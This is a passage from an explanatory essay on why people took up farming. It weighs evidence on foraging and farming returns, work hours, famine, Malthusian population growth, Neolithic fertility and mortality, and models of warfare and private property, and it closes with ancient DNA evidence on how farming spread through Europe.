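The adjustments make little difference, so the result depends mainly on the raw averages, and the foraging average is sensitive to individual estimates. It combines figures for the Aché of Paraguay (1,213), the Hadza of Tanzania (1,157), the Hiwi of Venezuela (1,674), a single antelope drive in the American Great Basin in 1917 (1,635) and a reconstruction of prehistoric foraging in the same region (2,629). Bowles acknowledges that the last figure may be too high. Without it, the foraging average drops to about 1,420 and the ratio rises to 0.73.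 Five of the 15 farming estimates are higher than the Hadza figure. Four of the 15 come from one Gambian village, so the farming estimates are not fully independent.

Most of the biases that Bowles lists make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, and the edible share of the first farmers' harvests may have been only two-thirds of the share he assumed. Farmers and their states had pushed recent foragers off the best land, particularly the coasts and rivers with plenty of fish. Counting calories also ignores protein, which foragers probably got more of. Recent farmers may have had less land per worker than the first farmers, which would make farming look worse than it was, but his correction for this is small and based on data from just 19 Gambian families. The true ratio could be well above or below 0.63, but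 the first farmers are unlikely to have got more food per hour than foragers in general.

### Why a forager might plant a little

Bowles argues that foragers might have tried farming even if it returned less than foraging did on average, because a forager deciding whether to plant would compare farming with the least rewarding food she currently gathers.

Suppose a family gets 2,500 kilocalories an hour from hunting, 1,500 from roots and 700 from small seeds, and eats the seeds only because there isn't enough of the other two. A garden that yields 950 an hour is worth planting if it replaces the seeds, even though the family's average return from foraging is much higher. Farming more than that would mean giving up roots at 1,500 an hour and planting poorer or more distant plots, so the family should farm only enough to replace the seeds. This fits the long period in which people in the Americas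 grew maize as a sideline.

The argument makes full-time farming harder to explain, because the incentive disappears just as farming becomes important. Bowles suggests that a few groups lived where farming was the better option, and that their way of life spread because they had more children or more military power. But his reasoning also assumes that wild foods remain as plentiful as before. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* (1972) that even a modest number of people soon use up the best food near their camp, and that foragers keep their returns high by moving. A settled group would have got less and less from foraging nearby, so a garden could have become its best option even if the returns never matched those of mobile foragers.

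### Hours of work

Sahlins estimated, mainly from two studies, that foragers spent three to five hours a day getting food. In 1948, researchers in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, found that people in two small camps spent four to five hours a day getting and preparing food. In 1964, the anthropologist Richard Lee followed a camp of !Kung, a Bushman people of the Kalahari, for four weeks. He found that adults spent little more than two hours a day hunting and gathering.

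Both studies are weak, as David Kaplan explains in *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”* (2000). The researchers in Arnhem Land had picked up the nine adults of one camp at a mission station and persuaded them to live on wild food. The group had no children to feed, and by the fifth day several of the men were so tired of the diet that they walked off to buy flour and rice. Lee's figure left out cooking, cracking nuts, fetching water and firewood, and making tools. When Lee later included such tasks, the total came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women.

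This refutes the popular idea that foragers worked a 15-hour week, but not Sahlins's more cautious claim that they worked no longer for their food than simple farmers did. He compared the !Kung with the Hanunóo of the Philippines, who averaged three hours and twenty minutes a day on their fields, a figure that also excludes cooking. Leaving out food processing may even understate farmers' work more than foragers', given how long it takes to grind maize.

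Broader comparisons show a modest difference between foragers and farmers. Bowles reports figures that Sackett compiled in a 1996 dissertation, in which foragers averaged 3.7 hours of productive work a day and farmers without draft animals averaged 4.2. This half-hour difference is small compared with the variation within each group. These farmers also used about 8 percent more energy on productive work than the foragers did. Farmers who had draft animals and grew crops for sale worked 5.5 hours, but the first farmers had no draft animals and did not grow crops for sale.

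In *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) counted housework and childcare as work in eight small-scale societies. Researchers had visited people at random times of day and noted what they were doing. Among people who did no work for the market, men worked about 45 hours a week and women about 53. The Efe of central Africa, the only group close to living entirely by foraging, worked the second least in a comparison that also included 14 industrialised countries. But the Efe sample was only 43 people, and working time varied widely among the other societies.

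Differences in climate, custom and wealth can distort any comparison between societies. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) largely avoided this problem in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* by comparing camps of a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. The Agta fish, hunt and gather, but some increasingly work on farms. Four times a day, the researchers recorded what everyone in ten camps was doing. Adults spent about a third of daylight hours at leisure.

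Non-foraging work made up between 0 and 80 percent of work outside camp, depending on the camp. People in camps that did more of it had less leisure. The decline was mainly among women, and among men it was too small to distinguish from chance. The trend implies that women in the most agricultural camps had over two and a half hours less leisure a day, about 22 percent of daylight, than women in camps that only foraged. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) puts the extra work at around ten hours a week. Housework did not differ significantly between camps, so the farming camps did not offset this extra work by doing less at home.

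Dyble and colleagues' study of the Agta is the best evidence that taking up farming reduces people's leisure. But few Agta own rice fields, and they mostly plant and harvest for other people, so the study measures the effect of joining a farming economy as labourers. Trade with farmers also makes foraging more rewarding than it was for prehistoric foragers, who had no farmers to trade with. The Agta trade about half of their fish and meat, and a kilogram of fish buys a kilogram of rice, which has about three and a half times the calories. On the other hand, Dyble and colleagues point out that modern wet rice is probably much more productive than the first crops, which would make early farming look better than it was.

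Leisure is also not always a benefit. Kaplan describes one !Kung area where, in 1974, high winds destroyed most of the nut crop and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped working because there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. They spent the time chatting and mending tools, which an observer timing their work would have recorded as leisure.

### Hunger and famine

Farmers and foragers run different risks. A forager who has a bad day or week can usually get food from others in the camp who have done better. A failed harvest tends to affect the whole village, and the next one is a year away. Stored grain offers limited protection because pests and rot take more of it each year. Bowles estimates that farmers who spread each harvest over two years would have done no better than those who ate it within one.

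Surveys of many societies do not support the old belief that foragers lived in constant danger of starvation. *Exploring the thrifty genotype's food-shortage assumptions* (2006) compared ethnographic accounts and found foragers no more exposed to food shortages than farmers. According to *Where Humans and Nature Collide* (2018), the anthropologist Colette Berbesque and colleagues used eight measures of famine to compare 186 societies, 36 of them foragers, and allowed for habitat quality, partly by using temperature as a guide to plant growth. Cosmos' *A new look at the paleo diet* reports that they found farmers more prone to famine, probably because farmers were more tied to one place.

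These surveys cover recent societies, and Berbesque's covers only the past 150 years. Some foragers in such records had help that prehistoric foragers lacked. When drought struck the Kalahari in 1979, for instance, the government distributed food. But farmers could also fall back on wild food. Sahlins notes that the farming neighbours of the !Kung and the Hadza turned to foraging during droughts. The first farmers had few people and much wild land around them, so they could presumably do the same, and they may have been safer than later peasants who could not.

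People who avoid famine can still go hungry. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung, reported that they were very thin and complained of hunger all year round. She thought that hunger contributed to many deaths from infection, although people rarely starved to death. About half of !Kung children died. These conditions make "affluent" a poor description of !Kung life, even if farmers lived no better.

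### How far living foragers resemble prehistoric ones

Sahlins knew that his evidence came from people whom farmers and colonists had driven onto poor land. He thought this strengthened his case, since foragers who lived tolerably in the Kalahari should have lived better in richer country. That is plausible for food, but recent foragers also had advantages, including metal tools and neighbours to trade with. In some places their numbers had fallen, leaving more wild food for each survivor. Recent foragers also vary greatly. Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, rejects the ideas that they are relics of the Palaeolithic and that they conform to one type.

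The data lack the most relevant foragers, those who already ate the plants that became crops. Bowles says that none of the foragers in his sample relied heavily on seeds and nuts, which can take as long to process as maize. To fill this gap, he compared gathering and farming one wild wheat, einkorn, using an experiment in Turkey in which the botanist Jack Harlan harvested wild stands by hand and with a flint sickle. Gathering yielded 1,074 kilocalories an hour, less than any of the five foraging estimates in his main sample, and farming yielded 1,147. After adjustment for risk and delay, farming yielded 91 to 98 percent as much as gathering.

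Bowles appears to have counted no time for clearing, sowing or weeding, so the return on farmed einkorn was probably lower than that. Even so, people who already spent their days collecting and grinding wild cereals would have lost much less by planting some than the Hadza or the Aché would.

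## How population growth absorbed the extra food

Farming fed far more people per hectare than foraging, but the population grew and consumed the extra food. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow any increase in food, and economists use versions of his theory to explain why farming did so little to raise ordinary farmers' standard of living.

### The Malthusian mechanism

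Suppose *L* people live on a fixed amount of land *X*, and *A* stands for the productivity of their methods. Income per head, which here mostly means food, is

*y* = *A*(*X*/*L*)^0.5

The exponent of 0.5 represents crowding. If the population doubles on the same land, people have to use smaller or poorer plots, and income per head falls by about 29 percent. Total output still rises, but only by 41 percent.

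Suppose also that births equal deaths at one level of income, which we call 1. Above it the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. Foragers start at this level. Farming then doubles *A*, so income jumps to 2. The population grows, which pushes income down until it is back at 1. This requires (*X*/*L*)^0.5 to halve, so *L* has to quadruple. The land now produces four times as much food, and each person gets what a forager used to get.

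The brief abundance that Diamond described could have lasted five or six generations or more than fifty, depending on how fast early farmers multiplied. A population growing at a yearly rate *r* takes about ln 4/*r* years to quadruple, which is about 140 years at 1 percent and 1,400 years at 0.1 percent. Halfway through that period, when the population has doubled, people are still 41 percent better off than the foragers were.

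This model shows that farming failed to make life permanently better, but not that it made life worse. The income at which births equal deaths does not depend on *A*, so population growth by itself returns people to their old standard of living and no lower. For farmers to end up poorer than foragers, either women must have had more children at a given income or fewer people must have died at it.

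The economist Brad DeLong chose the second explanation in his reply to Diamond, Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* He thinks farming was a "living-standard bonanza" for its discoverers and the generations after them. In the long run, though, living standards settle at the level where the average mother has one daughter who has children herself. Foragers risked their lives travelling and hunting, and constant moving was dangerous for small children. Farmers avoided these dangers, so they could replace themselves on less food, and their population grew until food per person fell to that level. DeLong agrees with Diamond that farmers were in much worse physical condition. But he says this doesn't settle whether farming was a disaster, which depends on whether it is better for a few people to live well than for many to live badly.

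In an invented example, yearly deaths per 1,000 people equal 40 divided by income, and foragers have 40 births per 1,000 people each year. When the forager population is constant, life expectancy at birth is 1,000 divided by the birth rate, or 25 years.

| Change | Income per head | Life expectancy at birth | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (foragers) | 1.0 | 25 | 1 |
| *A* doubles | 1.0 | 25 | 4 |
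| *A* doubles; deaths at any given income fall by a fifth | 0.8 | 25 | 6.25 |
| *A* doubles; births rise by a quarter | 0.8 | 20 | 6.25 |
| *A* doubles; births and deaths at any given income both rise by a quarter | 1.0 | 20 | 4 |

*Long-run results of the model with invented birth and death rates.*

If farming makes life safer, as DeLong supposes, people live as long as foragers did but have a fifth less to eat. If it raises births instead, they eat less and die younger. If it raises both births and disease, they die younger but eat as well as foragers did, because disease limits how many people share the land. So evidence that early farmers had enough food would not show that they were healthy.

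DeLong gives no evidence that farming made life safer, and signs of infection in early villages suggest that it did not for small children. His claim that income doubled also conflicts with Bowles's estimate that farming returned less food per hour than foraging. If Bowles is right, farming would have had the advantage only once the land was crowded, since foragers run short of game and wild plants long before farmers run short of fields. Farming could still feed a much larger population, but only if people kept up their numbers while eating less or working longer hours. A rise in births would then have to explain much of the population growth, as well as any fall in living standards.

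### Why births came closer together

Diamond thought that farming cut the gap between births from about four years to two. Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025), in *Demography of grandmothering*, found that Agta women had about 18 years between their first and last births, with an average of 2.7 years between births, which means seven or eight children. Over the same 18 years, Diamond's four-year gap would mean five or six children, and his two-year gap would mean ten.

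Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, argues that the main cause of the rise in fertility was the mother's energy balance. A nursing mother's cycles return only after three or four months of taking in more energy than she uses. Making milk, walking long distances and carrying a child all delay their return. A woman who stayed in one village and ate wheat, lentils and peas would become fertile again sooner.

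Cereals can be cooked into soft food, which may also have let mothers wean their babies earlier. *Bone spoons for prehistoric babies* identifies human tooth marks on bone spoons from Grad-Starčevo, a Neolithic site in Serbia. The spoons are consistent with mothers feeding babies something other than milk, but they can't show that farmers did so at a younger age than foragers.

The Nunamiut of northern Alaska are a useful modern case because they settled down without taking up farming. Their fertility rose sharply between 1950 and 1965, and Bocquet-Appel reports that the increase tracked their cereal imports. Other changes in their lives may have contributed, but farm work clearly did not.

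Bocquet-Appel's statistical test is less persuasive. He used data on 172 Indigenous societies of western North America at first contact with Europeans, and found denser populations where people moved less and ate more farmed food. He had no birth records, so he used population density as a stand-in for fertility. But farmland feeds more people per square mile, so farming societies would be denser even if their women had no more children than forager women. He also notes that settled farmers tend to abstain from sex for longer after a birth than mobile foragers do, which works against his theory.

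### The Neolithic demographic transition

Births rose with early farming, and deaths rose afterward, a pattern called the Neolithic demographic transition. Bocquet-Appel infers it from the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among all those aged 5 or over, which is higher in a growing population. He leaves out children under 5 because their small bones often don't survive.

In 138 cemeteries with nearly 20,000 skeletons, the share was 22 percent among mobile foragers and 25 percent among farmers. When he lined up 133 northern hemisphere cemeteries by the date farming reached each place, the rise was steeper, from about 20 percent to 30 percent in a thousand years. He estimates that this reflects a rise from 5.2 to about 7 births per woman. Wells and Stock, drawing on his work, cite a much larger increase for the Levant, from about 4.5 births to 10.

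The direction of change is more reliable than the numbers. For ten births to be the average, women with the Agta's 18-year childbearing span would have to give birth every two years, which is possible but extreme. The share of young skeletons would also rise if disease killed more children over the age of 5, even if the birth rate stayed the same. Many of the cemeteries are small, so chance can change the share considerably.

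Bocquet-Appel infers the rise in deaths from the fact that the population didn't explode, because cemeteries provide no separate measure of it. He estimates that births rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people a year. If deaths had stayed at 40, the population would have multiplied more than 300,000 times in a thousand years. He estimates that life expectancy at birth fell from about 25 years to 18. He blames dirty drinking water, human waste, shorter breastfeeding and new infections, which would have killed mostly children under 5.

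The inference is sound if births rose and stayed high. How soon deaths rose too matters more for welfare. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović, 2016) describes a version of the theory in which the population first grows by 1 to 2 percent a year, and then deaths catch up. In Bocquet-Appel's 2008 model, births and deaths rise almost together, and the population grows by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year. Slow growth would have let an initial gain in income last longer, but in his model growth was slow because more people were dying.

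The cemetery data also bear on Diamond's claim that population growth pushed foragers into farming. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) analysed 101 European cemeteries and found no sign of population growth among the foragers who came before farming. The share of young skeletons began to rise when farming arrived and kept rising for about 720 years. But migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so these data can't show whether crowding led people in the Near East to invent it.

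Evidence that foragers were crowded would not prove that crowding drove them to farm. Lemmen (2011), in *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture*, simulated a society in which technology and population each spur the other. Innovation was fastest when population pressure was high, so an archaeologist would have concluded that this pressure caused the shift to farming, even though population followed technology in the model's equations.

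### More surviving children, in worse health

The theory requires mothers to have had more surviving children even though more of their children died. Page, Viguier and colleagues tested this among the Agta in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016). Some Agta still move between temporary camps, while others have settled and grow some food. Blood tests on 345 people showed more viral and worm infections among the settled Agta, and more of their children died. But settled women had enough additional births that they still had more surviving children overall.

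Page, Dyble and colleagues put fertility at 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. If 70 percent of a mobile mother's children survived, she would have 4.6 surviving children. A settled mother would have as many with a survival rate of only 60 percent, but about three of her children would die, compared with about two of the mobile mother's.

The study compares people living in the same district at the same time, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated societies. It does not prove that settling caused the difference, since women with several small children may be more inclined to settle. Settled Agta also live near markets and wage work that no Neolithic village had. The general pattern extends beyond the Agta. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reviews societies with high birth rates and concludes that having many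 children often lowers each child's chance of survival, but rarely by enough that a woman with fewer births would have more surviving children.

In *Health versus fitness*, the anthropologist Patricia Lambert (2009) describes a conflict between health and fitness, the biological term for the number of descendants a person leaves. In her account, the origin and spread of farming may have worsened health while raising fitness. A way of life can spread because it produces more people, so a population can grow even when its people are sick.

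Evidence from a wider range of societies makes the link between farming and births look weaker. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, used data on 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Women had about 4.6 children in forager societies, 5.6 in societies with simple farming, and 4.1 in those with intensive farming. These figures are too uncertain to show that fertility differed between the three groups.

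Differences between individual women were clearer. Those who spent more of their working time farming tended to have more children, and those who spent more of it foraging probably had fewer. But an increase of one standard deviation in the share of work spent farming was associated with only a third of a child more, and in some societies the link was weak. Even a difference of three standard deviations would add one child, compared with the five or more that the Levant estimate implies. These figures make the highest estimates harder to believe, but they don't rule out a stronger effect in the Neolithic, because schooling and paid work lower fertility in many of these societies today.

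### Growth, booms and collapses

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, question whether farming sped up population growth. They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, since more people leave more material to date, and corrected for the loss of older material. Foragers in what are now Wyoming and Colorado increased by about 0.04 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, a rate that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. European populations that were farming, or turning to it, grew at about the same rate.

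Such slow growth requires births and deaths to be almost equal. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with the survival rates of recent foragers, an average of 4.11 births per woman produces growth of 0.04 percent. An average of 4.15 would double the growth rate. So if farming women had two more births each, deaths must have risen by almost the same amount. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that farming populations grew faster for thousands of years, but it is compatible with Bocquet-Appel's theory that farmers had both more births and more deaths.

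The radiocarbon evidence from Zahid and colleagues may not even rule out a large one-time increase in population. Quadrupling once in 7,000 years adds only 0.02 percentage points to the average yearly growth rate. Zahid and colleagues also gave every radiocarbon date equal weight, whereas Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager settlement. Counting dates without adjusting for this difference could miss the whole fourfold increase in the model above.

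Some regional evidence shows faster growth. On Kyushu, in southern Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a considerable change in the growth rate about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. The study covers a short period, so its result can't be compared directly with averages over several thousand years.

James Scott makes a related objection, pointing out that world population barely grew in the five millennia after people began to farm. He suspects that epidemics in crowded settlements wiped out most of the increase. The continental estimates that Zahid and colleagues cite suggest faster growth, of 0.03 to 0.05 percent a year. At those rates, a population would grow to between four and twelve times its original size over 5,000 years. All these figures are rough because there were no censuses. World totals are also a poor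 test of farming's effects, since most regions had few or no full-time farmers for much of that time. Scott's explanation may be right for some large villages, but the earliest DNA evidence of infections from animals comes from the end of the period or later.

In *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013) found that the arrival of farming set off a boom in regional populations, followed by a bust. Downey and colleagues found the same pattern in 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions of central and north-western Europe, where collapse typically followed the boom within centuries. Their cemetery data also show a dip, but it is small enough to be chance.

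Other regions had similar histories. In Serbia, Porčić and colleagues found that the population rose steeply after farmers arrived in about 6200 BC and fell sharply after about 5500 BC. They had only 72 dates for this period, and an apparent slump in the middle may only reflect archaeologists' preference for dating the earliest sites. For the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* draws on 5,263 dates. The population began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years.

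In the simple Malthusian model, population growth slows as income falls and the population levels off, so the model does not predict these collapses. A collapse requires another cause, such as exhausted soil, an epidemic, war or emigration. Downey and colleagues report that the busts do not line up with changes in climate. The model does imply that if half the people on a piece of land die or leave and the soil is still good, income per head rises by 41 percent. Some European farmers may therefore have eaten better after a collapse than their ancestors did at the height of the boom.

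## How farming groups displaced foraging groups

Farming kept spreading across Europe despite the population crashes, even where it made people sicker. The incentives Bowles describes might lead a forager to plant a little. But once some groups farmed, farming could also spread without more foragers choosing it, because farming groups could outgrow foraging groups.

### Selection between groups

Suppose farmers are 1 percent of a region's population and their numbers grow 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the foragers'. Farmers will make up 99 percent of the population after about 2,300 years. The ratio of farmers to foragers has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln 9,801/0.004 years. This can happen without any forager taking up farming or any farmer attacking anyone. The calculation uses only growth rates, so the result is the same even if every farmer is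 hungrier, sicker and more overworked than every forager.

A gap of 0.4 percentage points in annual growth is large for prehistory. Zahid and colleagues found that forager and European farming populations both grew by only about 0.04 percent a year over the long run. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* also reports similar growth rates for foragers in western North America and early farmers in the Near East. If the gap were only 0.04 points, farmers would need 23,000 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of the population, about twice as long as farming has existed.

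But these averages cover thousands of years and compare people on different continents. Displacement depended on the gap in growth rates between farmers and neighboring foragers when the farmers moved in. The population booms after farming reached Europe suggest that farmers multiplied quickly on new land, and foragers who were losing land may have declined at the same time. If the farming population grew by 0.2 percent a year and the foraging population shrank by 0.2 percent, the gap would be 0.4 percentage points.

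*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) describes how a growing population spreads like a wave. Each place fills up within a few centuries as the edge of the wave passes, but filling a continent takes much longer. Farming moved west across Europe at about a kilometre a year, so population growth could be fast at the frontier while the continental average stayed low.

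### Outbreeding, conquest, land and imitation

Farmers can become a large majority without displacing anyone, as long as there is enough land. By Diamond's figures, a forager needs ten square miles and a farmer a tenth of a square mile. Suppose a region of 100,000 square miles has 100 farmers and 9,900 foragers, and the farmers increase by 0.4 percent a year while the number of foragers stays constant. After about 1,150 years, farmers are half the population but need only 1 percent of the land. After 1,700 years, they are 90 percent of the population and need 9 percent of the land. Over the next 600 years, they come to need 98 percent of it, and the foragers can no longer live as they did. For most of this period, foragers could reasonably have regarded the farmers as harmless.

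In practice, trouble would start sooner, because farmers would settle the best places first and hunt the game nearby. Richerson and colleagues point out that this competition harms foragers even if nobody attacks them. Farmers might buy the land or persuade the foragers to join them. Otherwise, foragers face "a dismal choice of flight, submission, or military defense".

Foragers might also take up farming themselves to avoid being overrun, in which case their descendants would survive but their foraging way of life would end. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis for the Adoption* proposes that frequent raids favour larger groups, and that farming can reduce the tension between individual and group interests in such groups.

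| Route | What happens to foragers | Expected ancestry of later people |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreeding | They become a small minority | Mostly from farmers |
| Conquest | Farmers kill, capture or expel them | Mostly from farmers, perhaps with some forager mothers |
| Taking of good land | They lose the best sites and retreat or dwindle | Mostly from farmers, except on poor farmland |
| Imitation under threat | They farm in order to match their neighbours' strength | Mostly from foragers |

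These routes can overlap. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan, quoted in Heller's *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, argues that farming spread because it let people reproduce successfully by colonising new territory. This explanation combines outbreeding foragers with taking land.

### Arming to protect the harvest

Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) show in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition* that imitation under threat can leave everyone worse off. In their model, two equal groups divide their labour between hunting, farming and warfare, which means stealing the other group's food and protecting their own. Foragers can slip away from attackers, but farmers who fled would have to abandon their houses and stores. A farming group can therefore lose more food than a hunting group when military strength shifts against it.

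Each group divides its workers between food production and warfare to get the most food it can, taking the other group's choice as given. When farming becomes more productive, both groups have more to lose and more to steal, so both move workers from food production to warfare. Since the groups are equally strong, each steals as much as it loses, and the extra effort is wasted.

Whether this waste outweighs the benefit of better farming depends on how vulnerable farm food is. When doubling the labour spent on a task raises its output by 41 percent, better farming can reduce consumption only if farming income is more than twice as sensitive to military strength as hunting income. In three of Rowthorn and Seabright's four main examples, consumption falls as farming improves and then recovers, while in the fourth it never falls. At the low points in those three, the groups spend 22, 33 and 55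 percent of their labour on warfare. Rowthorn and Seabright call the last figure extreme and the other two more realistic.

Refusing a small improvement doesn't help a group. In a case from the most extreme example, a group that adopts one alone gains 2.51 units of food while its neighbour loses 2.87. If the neighbour adopts it too, both end up 0.36 units worse off than at the start. Each group does better by adopting the improvement whether or not the other does, but both would do better if neither adopted it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rowthorn and Seabright add that the incentive to adopt gets stronger as more of a group's neighbours do so.

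Unlike the simple Malthusian model, this one explains how farming could have made people poorer. The loss does not require population growth, and groups could have taken up farming even if they knew exactly what would happen.

There is little evidence that early farmers devoted so much labour to defence. Rowthorn and Seabright cite the walls of Jericho, in the Jordan valley, and massive ditches there and at Banpo, a Neolithic village in China. But some archaeologists think the Jericho wall was built against floods, and we can't tell from a ditch what share of their labour people devoted to defence, since guard duty leaves hardly any trace. The model also leaves out alliances and marriages between groups, which could have reduced the labour needed for defence.

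### Farming and private property

Farmers could lose a harvest to their own group as well as to raiders. Two men from the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, once planted some rice. Other Batek harvested it and shared it with the whole group, as custom required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up farming. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, use this case to illustrate why so few foragers became farmers independently.

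They argue that people won't clear land, sow and store grain unless they can keep the harvest. But private property is hard to establish among mobile foragers, whose food is scattered and often moving. Farming makes property much easier to establish and sustain because everyone can see who owns each field or pen.

People in their model follow one of two rules. Sharers divide food equally and fight anyone known to refuse. Owners keep what they produce and usually respect what others produce. A lone owner among sharers is constantly in costly fights, so owning pays only once enough people do it. The share of owners needed is

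*B* = [*v*(1 − *m*) + *c*(1 + *m*)]/2*c*

*v* is the value of the food, *c* is the harm from losing a fight and *m* is the chance that one owner disputes another's possession. If *c* is twice *v*, *B* falls from 90 percent when *m* is 0.6 to 78 percent when *m* is 0.1. Clearer possession therefore makes it easier for private property to take hold.

Passing the 78 percent threshold by chance is still unlikely. In a village of ten families, at least eight would have to try ownership in the same year. If each family has a one-in-five chance of trying it in any year, that would happen about once in 13,000 years. In a village of 100 families it would practically never happen. Bowles and Choi accept that chance alone may be too slow in larger villages, and suggest that people there may have discussed the change and agreed on it.

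Once property is secure, farming can be worthwhile even if it produces less food per hour of work, because fewer people dispute the harvest. In the sequence that Bowles and Choi consider most likely, the more stable climate after the ice age allowed some foragers to settle at places with plenty of wild food. They came to own houses and stored food, and later extended the same rights to crops and animals. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, people probably owned nets and other fishing gear before they grew lima beans and avocados.

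This revises their earlier view. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), they used simulations to argue that farming and private property emerged together, and Bowles told the Santa Fe Institute (2013) that neither was viable alone. They now think that some private property came first, although farming may then have helped it spread.

Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015) rebuilt the 2013 model in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*. With past climate variability included, the model reproduces the approximate dates at which farming and property appeared. It also produces farming even when farming is no more productive than foraging. Group size, conservatism and property rights affected the result most, while the chance of conflict between groups made little difference. Matching one set of dates is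 a weak test, though, because nobody knows the right values for most of the model's settings.

The 2019 model can also fit very different histories. Foragers in California owned stored goods, boats and bead money but did not farm. Bowles and Choi explain this by saying that farming was still not worthwhile there. That may be true, but their explanation means that property without farming does not count as evidence against the model.

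Rowthorn and Seabright treat crops as easier to steal than wild food, while Bowles and Choi treat them as easier to own. These assumptions are compatible, because people in a village may respect each other's fields and still be raided by the next village.

Bowles and Choi also claim that farming began in populations that were stable or shrinking, which contradicts Diamond's idea that crowding forced people into it. They cite cemetery evidence, which is generally uncertain, that the first farming in the Levant followed almost 800 years without population growth and that the declines before farming in Europe and North America lasted even longer. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* describes a modelling study that found that conditions in every known centre of domestication favoured denser populations at the time. The study estimated how many people the environment could support,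 so actual numbers might still have been low. The two findings conflict over whether population was growing, but neither supports the idea that worsening conditions drove people to farm.

### Impossible in the ice age, compulsory afterwards

For tens of thousands of years, foragers had known how plants grow, so any theory has to explain why farming appeared only after the ice age. Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the ice age. Ice-age climates were dry and changed violently, often within decades. Off the coast of California, sea temperatures swung by about 8°C, compared with 2°C since the ice age ended. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Ice-age air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the warm period, and plants grow more slowly with less of it.

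Foragers at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, cultivated wild cereals for a time about 23,000 years ago, during the last ice age. But it takes thousands of years to develop the crops, tools, balanced diet and yearly routine that can support a village. Even in the Near East, where the change was fast, it took about 4,000 years. Richerson and colleagues think the ice-age climate never stayed stable for long enough.

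They also reject the idea that humans did not become crowded until then. A population that can grow by 1 percent a year goes from 1 percent of what the land can support to 99 percent in about 920 years. (This is the calculation from the example above, with a 1 percent growth rate in place of the 0.4-point gap.) People must therefore have reached the limits of their food supply many times during the ice age without taking up farming.

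Richerson and colleagues argue that farming became compulsory in the long run after the climate settled. In what they call a competitive ratchet, groups that got more food from an acre grew and pushed out groups that got less, so their neighbours had to intensify food production too or lose their land. This process doesn't require farming to be more productive per hour of work, so it is compatible with Bowles's estimates.

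The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. Farming began independently about ten times after the ice age and, as far as anyone knows, never before. That pattern is hard to attribute to chance. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* also attributes the timing to climate, but emphasises stronger seasons, which made it more worthwhile to settle down and store food.

The claim that farming was "compulsory in the long run" is harder to test because it has no time limit. Foragers still held good farmland in California and Australia when Europeans arrived, more than 11,000 years after the ice age ended. Richerson and colleagues reply that people in both places had begun to use plants more intensively about 4,000 years ago, so they were also moving toward farming, but more slowly. Perhaps they would have farmed eventually, but we can't know because European conquest interrupted the process.

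### What ancient DNA shows about Europe

Europe is a good place to study how farming spread because its first farmers came from western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and differed genetically from the local foragers. As *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde et al., 2026) summarises, descendants of the Anatolian farmers mixed with foragers across most of the continent between 6500 and 4000 BC, and 70 to 100 percent of the ancestry in each region changed.

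Imitation therefore can't have been the main route in most of Europe. But the DNA doesn't distinguish well between farmers having more children than the foragers, conquering them and taking their land, because gradual outnumbering and massacre could leave much the same genetic record. Surviving forager ancestry doesn't prove that the groups mixed peacefully either, because farmers could also have had children with captives.

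Olalde and colleagues then studied an exception, the wetlands, river valleys and coasts around the lower Rhine and Meuse in the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. They analyzed DNA from 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BC. About half of the ancestry there still came from foragers some 3,000 years after the forager share had fallen much lower in most of Europe. The farmer ancestry came largely from women who joined the local communities, but DNA can't show whether they married in or were captured.

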